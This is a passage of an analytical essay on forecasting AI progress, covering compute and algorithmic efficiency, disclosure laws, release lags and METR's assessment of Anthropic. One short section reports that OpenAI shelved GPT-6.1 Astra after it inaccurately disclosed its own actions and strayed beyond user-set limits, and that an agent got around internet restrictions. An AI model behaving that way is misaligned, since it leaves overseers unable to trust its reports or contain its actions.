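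Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because companies could not keep expanding post-training tenfold every few months without increasing their total training budget. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later, but outsiders can't check the prediction properly unless OpenAI publishes the compute figures.

### Dividing progress between compute and methods

Researchers often combine the two sources of progress into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a year's improvement on benchmarks corresponds to a 30-fold rise in effective compute. If physical compute grew fivefold, better methods account for a factor of six. If it only doubled, they account for a factor of 15.

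The second case is plausible. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, equivalent to growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. Over the same period, the compute of the very largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of those runs, such as the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly produce better models than those of competitors.

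The table shows how the division changes a forecast. It gives the yearly growth in effective compute after a slowdown and the resulting doubling time for a time horizon that had been doubling every four months. The calculation assumes that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute.

| Scenario | Compute had grown 5 times, methods 6 times | Compute had grown 2 times, methods 15 times |
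|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 30 times, 4 months | 30 times, 4 months |
| Growth rate of compute halves, methods continue | 13 times, 5.2 months | 21 times, 4.5 months |
| Compute stops growing, methods continue | 6 times, 7.6 months | 15 times, 5 months |
| Growth rates of compute and methods both halve | 5.5 times, 8 months | 5.5 times, 8 months |

If methods keep improving at their old pace, a forecaster who credits them with most of the progress has less reason to worry about a chip shortage. The last row shows what Whitfill and colleagues expect. In their model, better methods come from experiments, which also need compute, so halving compute growth halves progress however the credit is divided between methods and compute. Outsiders would therefore need to know how much compute companies use for experiments, how much those experiments improve their methods, and how large the final training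 runs are.

In a rare disclosure, two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models made up about 23 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, compared with an earlier estimate of 10 percent for OpenAI in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

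These are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations, because experiments waste more chip time on waiting, failed jobs and debugging. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

A company whose final training runs use a small share of its compute can hide a slowdown in its total compute. If final runs take 10 percent of research compute, the company could double that share by cutting the compute for other research by a ninth. Its public models might then keep improving for a while even as it ran fewer of the experiments that produce later methods.

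### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated from language models published between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months. That is a reduction by a factor of nearly three a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The capability scores behind the ECI give a higher rate, about a factor of six a year. Estimates of catch-up progress, which measure how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one, run from a factor of 16 to a factor of 60 a year.

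The estimates differ partly because some use benchmark scores, which include the benefit of reasoning training, while others use prediction error on text, which misses most of it. If reasoning techniques cut the amount of pretraining needed tenfold, they delivered in one step about two years' progress at the rate of threefold a year. An estimate that spans late 2024 would therefore show faster progress than one that ends in 2023, which would exclude that step.

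Catch-up estimates depend on which model sets the starting point. Suppose an inefficient developer is first to reach some score and uses 10^26 FLOP, although the best available methods would have needed only 2 × 10^25. A year later, an efficient developer reaches the same score with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute used has fallen 25-fold, but the best methods have improved only fivefold. Critics of the high estimates name Grok 3 and the largest Llama models as inefficient starting points, and expect that excluding them would bring the results back towards earlier estimates. The higher figure is still useful for predicting how soon others can match the most capable model available with much less compute.

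Developers can also train a model on an earlier model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train Claude, so its methods look more efficient than they are.

All of these estimates rely on models whose compute outsiders know or can guess. These include many open models but few recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If open models adopt the leading companies' methods with a constant delay, the estimated rate of progress is correct and only the level is out of date. The estimated rate is too low if secrecy is lengthening the delay, and too high if distillation is shortening it. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

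In the effective-compute example, the physical compute needed for a 30-fold gain depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the gain requires ten times as much physical compute. If they improve 16-fold, it requires slightly less than twice as much, and if they improve 60-fold, physical compute would have to fall by half. A 60-fold rate can't plausibly describe progress at the frontier while companies are multiplying their spending, unless total progress is also much faster than 30-fold.

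### What Anthropic's listing documents reveal

Denain and Wu hoped that the large American laboratories would provide better data when they listed their shares. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). The documents don't break this spending down into training, research and serving.

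Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate for free users. That left at least $5.9 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, nearly five times the equivalent figure for early 2025. Research spending therefore grew about as fast as Epoch AI's trend in training compute, though the mix of uses may have changed.

The figure still gives only a vague idea of the size of Anthropic's training runs. If final runs took 10 to 23 percent of the $5.9 billion, and chip prices and efficiency were in the ranges Denain and Wu used for the Chinese companies, Anthropic's final runs in those six months totaled between 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Newer chips that perform more operations per dollar would raise the estimate, and heavy internal use of Claude would lower it. Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 FLOP for Mythos Preview alone is near the top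 of the range.

The documents are more informative about the future. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November put its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic swung from an operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third partly because it rented $5 billion of compute at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its long-term contracts cost much less for comparable capacity.

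That is about four times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026, and the midpoints of the two periods are a year apart. The same measure grew 3.8-fold over the previous year. Payments due differ from accounting expenses, and much of the capacity will serve customers. But the contracts show no slowdown in Anthropic's spending before late 2027, which is evidence about the inflection point that no benchmark could provide.

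### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' parameters, training compute and training time. The European Commission's AI Office can request these documents but must keep them confidential. Developers must also notify the Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and publish a summary of the training content. The public learns something about data sources but almost nothing about compute. The Commission has to publish a list of models it considers a systemic risk, but being listed reveals little about a model's compute, because GPT-4 had probably passed the threshold by 2023.

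California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model that summarizes their risk assessments. They send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. The law doesn't require them to publish training compute, and they may redact trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

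These laws are meant to prevent harm, so it is not surprising that they help forecasting only modestly. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher on transparency, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The public has so far learned more about Anthropic's compute from disclosures under securities law than from those under AI law.

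### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

The commercial argument for secrecy is strong. If 77 to 90 percent of research compute spending goes to work other than final training runs, a rival who learns which ideas worked can avoid much of that spending. Detailed methods could also help governments or criminals build powerful models without safeguards. Laboratories that worry about the speed of AI development also argue that publishing their methods would make everyone faster. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish used this argument to defend the redactions in METR's assessment.

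Wan and colleagues argue that the public needs transparency because AI companies make decisions with large effects on society. Outsiders also need some of the companies' data to check a claim that progress will continue or a warning that it is accelerating. These checks matter because governments are deciding how quickly to prepare for more capable systems, and the companies with the best evidence have a financial interest in how investors and officials judge the pace of progress.

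Most arguments for secrecy concern methods, but forecasters could learn a lot from a few totals, such as the compute used for each final training run and for all experiments each year. These totals would show how much compute a company used but not which methods worked, though they could still give competitors some help. If OpenAI had announced in August 2025 that GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5, it would have confirmed to competitors that post-training was the better use of compute. By the following year, that information would have been much less useful to competitors, but forecasters could still have used it to correct their curves.

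Companies could therefore publish totals after a delay of a year or so. The AI Office could also publish an industry total of the figures it is entitled to request, if its confidentiality rules allow it. But only a handful of companies train the largest models, so each could subtract its own figure from the industry total and learn a good deal about the others.

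## Unreleased models and the delay before release

Public charts plot models by release date, so they trail progress inside the laboratories. This release lag is the time between a laboratory having a capability and outsiders being able to measure it. When the lag changes, the public curve can bend even if progress inside the laboratories is steady.

### How a changing lag bends the curve

Let C(t) be the capability of the best model inside the laboratories at time t, and L(t) the release lag. Outsiders at time t see P(t) = C(t - L(t)). By the chain rule, the public curve rises at the rate

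P'(t) = C'(t - L(t))·(1 - L'(t))

where L' is the change in the lag per unit of time. If true progress is steady, outsiders measure the true rate multiplied by (1 - L').

If the lag before release grows from three months to nine over a year, outsiders see only six months of progress in that year. In January they see what the laboratories could do the previous October, and a year later they see what the laboratories could do the previous April. If the lag instead shrinks from nine months to three, they see eighteen months of progress in a year.

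| Lag over one year | L' | Gain outsiders see if the true gain is 14 ECI points | Doubling time outsiders see if the true one is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 14 points | 4 months |
| Grows from 3 to 9 months | 0.5 | 7 points | 8 months |
| Shrinks from 9 to 3 months | -0.5 | 21 points | 2.7 months |
| Grows from 3 to 15 months (no releases) | 1 | 0 points | no growth |

A growing lag can make public progress look like an S-curve, since a logistic curve's doubling time has also doubled by its inflection point. The resemblance lasts only while the lag grows. Once the lag settles at nine months, the public curve returns to full speed, which looks like a sudden acceleration. The lag can't shrink below zero, so closing a nine-month lag can add at most nine months of extra progress to the public curve.

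A constant lag only shifts the curve to the right, but it leaves outsiders further behind when progress speeds up. With a four-month lag, outsiders are 4.7 ECI points behind if the laboratories gain 14 points a year and 9.3 points behind if they gain 28. Outsiders also learn of the speed-up four months late.

Academic papers add a further delay, and two studies show it growing. *Frontier Lag* found that the gap between the models tested in papers and the frontier widened by about 4 ECI points a year while the frontier rose by 12.5, so readers saw progress at two-thirds of its real speed. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the average age of the newest model family named in each study rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

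### From Q* to o1

OpenAI's first reasoning model is the best-known case of a long delay. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a discovery connected with a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project, now called Strawberry, used a special kind of post-training to improve reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 but kept the details of its method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a recipe for training a reasoning model with the release of R1. For one version, reinforcement learning alone, on problems with checkable answers, raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from 16 to 71 percent.

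In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck counts this as ten months of secrecy. That probably overstates the delay before release, because the system Reuters described in 2023 was far weaker than o1, and OpenAI spent at least part of the ten months turning a promising method into a strong model.

In mid-2024, an outsider could see that the ECI record had stayed flat for a year after GPT-4, then risen to about 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The press reports were a good reason to distrust any forecast of a plateau based on that record alone. But they gave no scores to chart, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the method would work beyond mathematics or when OpenAI would release it. A careful forecaster could have allowed for a jump but had no basis for predicting its size.

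The outsider also didn't know about OpenAI's disappointing results for Orion, which the press did not report until that November. Even rival laboratories may not have known about reinforcement learning with a chain of thought. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed they did.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but only selected partners could use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called it the company's most capable model to date. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the 244-page card was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Outsiders saw the model's scores six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February, and most could not run their own tests.

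Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, fifteen weeks after its staff first used Mythos Preview. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's safeguards block requests about security, biology and chemistry, among other subjects, so the public still couldn't use the model's full abilities in cybersecurity. Anthropic has kept the same division with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives Fable's scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted.

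OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. A chart of released models therefore leaves out its improvement on complex tasks, though only briefly, since Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

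OpenAI had at least one other unreleased model at the time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September ran on a different model. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes announcement. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

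METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. One finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October, according to The Indian Express. When METR published its assessment on 5 November, the oldest had been finished for three to four months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that adding these models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice isn't new.

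*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or producing training data. Such a model can speed up the development of its successors before any outsider has tested it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally before release, and that a company could use a model internally without ever releasing it.

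### Estimates of the gap

Published estimates of the delay before release depend on the starting point they use. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released the first version in June 2024, which implies a delay of two to five months. If he meant the updated version from October, the delay was six to nine months.

| Model | Start of the clock | End of the clock | Lag |
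|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Training | Release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
| o1 | Press reports of Q*, November 2023 | Preview release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 2026 | Publication of scores, April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Fable 5 | First internal use of Mythos Preview | Release, June 2026 | 15 weeks |

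The figure for GPT-4 includes time spent on post-training and testing. The model that came out of pretraining was not yet the one outsiders later measured, so the figure overstates how long the finished model's capabilities existed before release.

Buck made a broader estimate by imagining a choice between the private information of an employee at a leading AI company and a crystal ball that shows what outsiders will know some months from now. He would value the two equally if the crystal ball looked about 2.5 months ahead, though he isn't very sure of the number. The company staff he asked gave a similar median. The estimate measures how useful the information is for making AI safer, and Buck already hears more rumours than most people, so it is not a direct estimate of how far ahead the internal models are.

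A rough calculation from these figures suggests that shorter lags explain only part of the apparent acceleration since 2024. If the lag fell from ten months in September 2024 to 2.5 months two years later, L' averaged -0.31 and the public curve rose 31 percent faster than capability inside the laboratories. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI had sped up by 90 percent. If the lag had been constant before September 2024, a real speed-up of about 45 percent would remain after correcting for the shorter lag. The real speed-up would be larger if the lag started below ten months, as it probably did, and smaller if the lag had been growing before 2024.

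The lag could soon grow again. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who clearly answered, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. Buck expects competition to keep the lag short until one company is so far ahead that it no longer needs to release its best model.

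If they are right, the public curve could fail to show an acceleration just when people most need to know about it. Suppose progress inside the laboratories doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year while the delay before release grows by six months each year. Outsiders would still measure 14 points a year and see no acceleration.

### Selective announcements and unreported failures

Companies can also announce results before they release the model that produced them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how OpenAI announced in the summer of 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, months before it planned to release the model. Such an announcement shows that a capability exists, but it may mislead readers about the model's usual performance. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving each of twenty unrelated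 problems has an 88 percent chance of solving at least one. If its developer reports only the success, and not how many problems the model attempted, readers may think the model much stronger than it is.

Failed training runs also bias forecasts upward. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 ECI points in half of all runs and 2 points in the other half, and that companies release only the better models. Outsiders would conclude that a tenfold increase adds 10 points, when the average is 6. Their forecasts would be too high even though the released models' scores were all correct. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains, which may be an example of an unpublished disappointment.

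Companies have a financial incentive to appear to be accelerating, because investors will usually pay more for a company whose products are improving faster. METR's assessment appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company that appears far ahead may attract regulators and imitators. AI Frontiers adds that a company with a model that speeds up research gains by keeping it from competitors. A company can exaggerate and hide its progress at the same time, because the incentive to exaggerate mostly affects announcements and the incentive to hide affects releases.

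Outsiders may also underestimate a model they can use. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. The number is rough, but a laboratory can certainly let a model reason longer and make more attempts than most outside testers can.

| What outsiders do not see | Effect on the public picture |
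|---|---|
| Finished models awaiting release, with a constant lag | Level too low, growth rate correct if progress is steady |
| A lengthening lag | Growth rate too low, possible false slowdown |
| A shortening lag | Growth rate too high, possible false acceleration |
| Abilities that safeguards or restricted access block | Level too low in fields such as cybersecurity |
| Heavier use of compute inside laboratories | Level too low |
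| Failed or disappointing training runs | Past scores correct, forecasts too high |
| Unsuccessful attempts behind an announced success | Typical ability looks too high |

These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Someone who follows only benchmark charts will mostly encounter errors that make AI look weaker, and the reverse is true for someone who follows only company announcements.

### How large a hidden lead could be

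Companies find it hard to keep a large lead secret, partly because researchers change employers. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two names on OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, went on to co-found Anthropic. Buck says some companies track rumours about their competitors well, and that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. This movement of researchers spreads secrets mainly among the laboratories, which makes a large lead for one company less likely, but a method that three companies know can still be unpublished.

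Other secrets get out by accident or theft. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Such leaks can reveal that a model or method exists, but they rarely include the scores needed to place it on a curve.

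Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide more systematic evidence. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have been an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, behind the best closed models. The gap is larger on private benchmarks, which developers can't easily prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* measured how long after a closed model an open one first reached each of a series of scores. The delay was eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

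These studies compare open models with released closed ones, so they don't measure laboratories' unreleased work. But they make a very large secret lead in methods less plausible. A company with such a lead would probably use its methods in the models it sells, and developers with less compute would then struggle to match those models within months. Distillation weakens this argument, because an open-weight developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities by training on its outputs, without discovering the methods used to build it.

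Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the open-weight GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners gained access to Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. That was about five and a half months after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally. In Anthropic's own cybersecurity comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete working exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Distillation is less likely to explain the similar results here, because few people had access to Mythos Preview and Fable 5 blocked security questions.

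Other security measurements give longer delays. Lbath and colleagues found that open models were about eight months behind closed ones on twelve benchmarks. They also looked for documented cases of AI agents finding real software flaws without human help. The first documented open-weight system whose reported flaws were mostly genuine came about ten months after the first such system of any kind. The researchers treat ten months as an upper limit, because someone may have used an open model this way earlier without publishing the result.

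A laboratory's lead can be larger than average just after a breakthrough. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. Outsiders see the cycle start only when the new model appears, so the time the laboratory spends developing the method in secret adds to the delay that these studies measure.

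A lead of 2.5 months would be worth about 3 ECI points at 14 points a year, or 6 points at twice that pace. At 5 points per doubling, the best internal model's time horizon would be 1.5 or 2.2 times as long as the best public model's. The errors in METR's estimates for the strongest models are about as large. Steady internal progress would look like a two-year plateau from outside only if the lag grew by two years, far longer than the lag in any of the cases here. A change of pace within the past three or four months could still be invisible from outside. Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 in roughly the four months before METR's assessment.

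## What outside evaluators found inside Anthropic

METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess progress from the past few months, which tests of released models can't show. They concluded, in an assessment published on 5 November, that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its own use of AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

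### What METR could see

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outside evaluators usually have less to work with. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. Such tests can measure a model's ability but provide little evidence of how fast its developer has been working.

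At Anthropic, METR saw benchmark results for unreleased models, the compute used for different kinds of training, and the history of the company's algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also saw staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model, and it conducted about 15 interviews. METR, as quoted by Zvi, says that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive.

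NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR still depended on Anthropic for its evidence. Two Anthropic researchers spent much of their time collecting data, analysing it and commenting on METR's work. METR believes that nobody at Anthropic knows more than these two about measuring the acceleration. Their help made the assessment better informed, but METR may also have inherited their blind spots.

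The result contradicted METR's expectations. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### The estimates

METR's main statistical evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The table gives the different estimates of how much faster progress has become.

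| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, as given in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| AECI, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

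If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, Anthropic made about as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous two years. The 95 percent interval accounts for chance variation under one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods widen the range to include almost no acceleration. The judgement of "about 2" also draws on evidence METR could not publish. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with that judgement, but some disagreed.

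Anthropic had calculated the same factor of 1.9 in April, but that estimate depended heavily on one model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's estimate covers a longer period and several later models, including the unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4.

These later models help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose Anthropic's index had kept rising at its earlier rate of 15.5 points a year, apart from a single 8-point jump in April 2026. Its average rate since October 2025 would have been 1.7 times the old rate by July 2026, but only 1.5 times by October 2026, because the jump would be spread over more months. The slope of a fitted line would respond more slowly, but it would also fall eventually. METR's estimate rose when METR added the later models. Zvi concludes that the public models alone were compatible with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old pace, but that the internal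 models rule this out.

That conclusion is a little too firm, because it depends on the models' dates as well as their scores. A gain of 26 points in twelve months is 1.7 times the old rate, but dating the last model five or six weeks earlier raises that to 1.9 times. Training ends weeks or months before release, so dating unreleased models by the end of training and released models by their release would make the line steeper even if the pace of progress were constant.

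The lower figure for all developers is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, which would make the recent speed-up look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, such tuning could have inflated the competitors' earlier growth, and Anthropic's trend would be a better guide to real ability.

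A simpler possibility is that Anthropic has accelerated more than the rest of the industry. The public record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 19 points a year since GPT-5, compared with 14 on the earlier trend, which is also a factor of about 1.4. Epoch AI changed its method in November, which may have affected the newest scores.

### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute certainly grew, but when compute multiplies at a steady rate, a capability index tends to rise by a steady number of points. To cause the acceleration, compute would have had to multiply faster than before.

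Going from 15.5 points a year to 1.9 times that rate adds about 14 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points. If ten times the compute does the same, growth in training compute would have had to rise from fivefold to about fortyfold a year to explain the whole change. Anthropic's total spending on compute grew 3.8-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. Cheaper computing and a larger share for training could raise the growth somewhat, but hardly to fortyfold. These public figures make METR's claim plausible even without the redacted data.

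If compute did not cause the speed-up, Anthropic must have been finding better methods or producing better training data more quickly. AI could be responsible, but so could more researchers, more experiments or a few lucky discoveries. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026. It calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

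The 80 percent is a share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 0.8 of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without the added help from AI, so that help sped up progress by about two-thirds. If AI caused only half the increase, it sped up progress by a third. Either way, people still do much of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller role, though METR saw signs that this could soon change.

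The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace, but also with very different figures. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive in October as they would have been without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the whole company's pace.

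A rough calculation shows that the polls are consistent with very different increases in research effort. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, the reported 12-fold gain in labour multiplies research effort by 2.3. If people overestimate their gain and it is really threefold, effort rises only 1.4-fold. If the reported gain is right but labour accounts for two-thirds, effort rises more than fivefold.

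In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the wording could have influenced the replies. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to estimate such gains accurately.

Employees may not agree on what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition for an earlier Anthropic figure, under which AI must help the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without AI, in meetings as well as in programming. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Someone who now writes code four times as fast but still waits a week for an experiment to finish could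 honestly report a fourfold gain and fall far short of that standard.

### Other explanations

One of the explanations Todd found most plausible for Mythos Preview was that Anthropic was simply catching up, and the public index allows a rough check. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February 2026, about 2.2 points below the industry trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, about 6 points above it. Of the 19 points gained, about 11 match the trend's growth over those nine months, 2 closed the gap, and 6 took Anthropic past the trend. Catching up therefore explains about a quarter of the 8 extra points.

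METR also lists an unusually slow pace before October 2025 as a reason its estimate could be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace in that period was 19 points a year instead of 15.5, the same recent growth would be an acceleration of about 1.55 times instead of 1.9. The recent growth itself would still be about 29 points a year (1.9 times 15.5) on Anthropic's internal index, roughly twice the industry's earlier trend if points on the two indices are comparable.

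Another possibility is that Anthropic has become better at training models for the kind of task in its index. Forecasting AI Futures suggested after the release of Mythos Preview that the company may optimise more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's independent ones. METR suggested the reverse, that Anthropic tunes its models less than its competitors do. A constant amount of tuning would raise the scores without changing the slope, so this explanation works only if tuning has increased since October 2025.

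METR partly accepts the objection. It limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and is less sure how far the acceleration extends to messier work. Internal task data from OpenAI and Google give some reason for caution, because success on real work there lags well behind benchmark trends. But METR also mentions that growth in the AECI has at times understated the growth in real-world impact, and that some of Anthropic's growth rates have risen further in recent months.

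The economists Garicano and Imas emphasize spending and other inputs. A company that spends several times more on research each year should discover more, with or without help from AI. Anthropic's compute spending on research, training and internal use grew nearly fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. Most of Anthropic's progress could therefore come from larger inputs, even if most of the acceleration in that progress comes from AI.

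These inputs could also explain the acceleration only if they had grown faster than before or become more productive. METR rules this out for training compute. It is less certain about the rest, and lists non-AI factors in Anthropic's research among the things it may have underrated. METR's guess leaves a fifth of the acceleration for extra staff, data and experiments, but they could account for more. AI's contribution also overlaps with spending. If Anthropic buys chips to run thousands of AI agents, an accountant would record compute spending, while METR would count the research those agents speed up as AI's contribution.

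### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and the findings did depend on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

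Anthropic says it made the cuts to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR writes that, as a result, the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such important questions. Readers can't examine the evidence, compare it with other sources or reach their own conclusions.

Zvi takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. Publishing the evidence might therefore widen the disagreement. Zvi also backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let officials study the full report without giving it to competitors.

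The redactions matter most for judging whether progress is near an inflection point. METR had access to data that could reveal an approaching shortage inside Anthropic, which might be the best early warning of a slowdown. It found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't tell which ones METR worried about or why it changed its mind.

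METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. The factor of two alone doesn't establish this risk, because AI can double the effect of growing compute and staff while the feedback loop remains too weak to sustain itself. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal figures, Todd expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and finds nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend on the growth of the past several months continuing through the stages of research that AI now does worst.

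### The public and private risk reports

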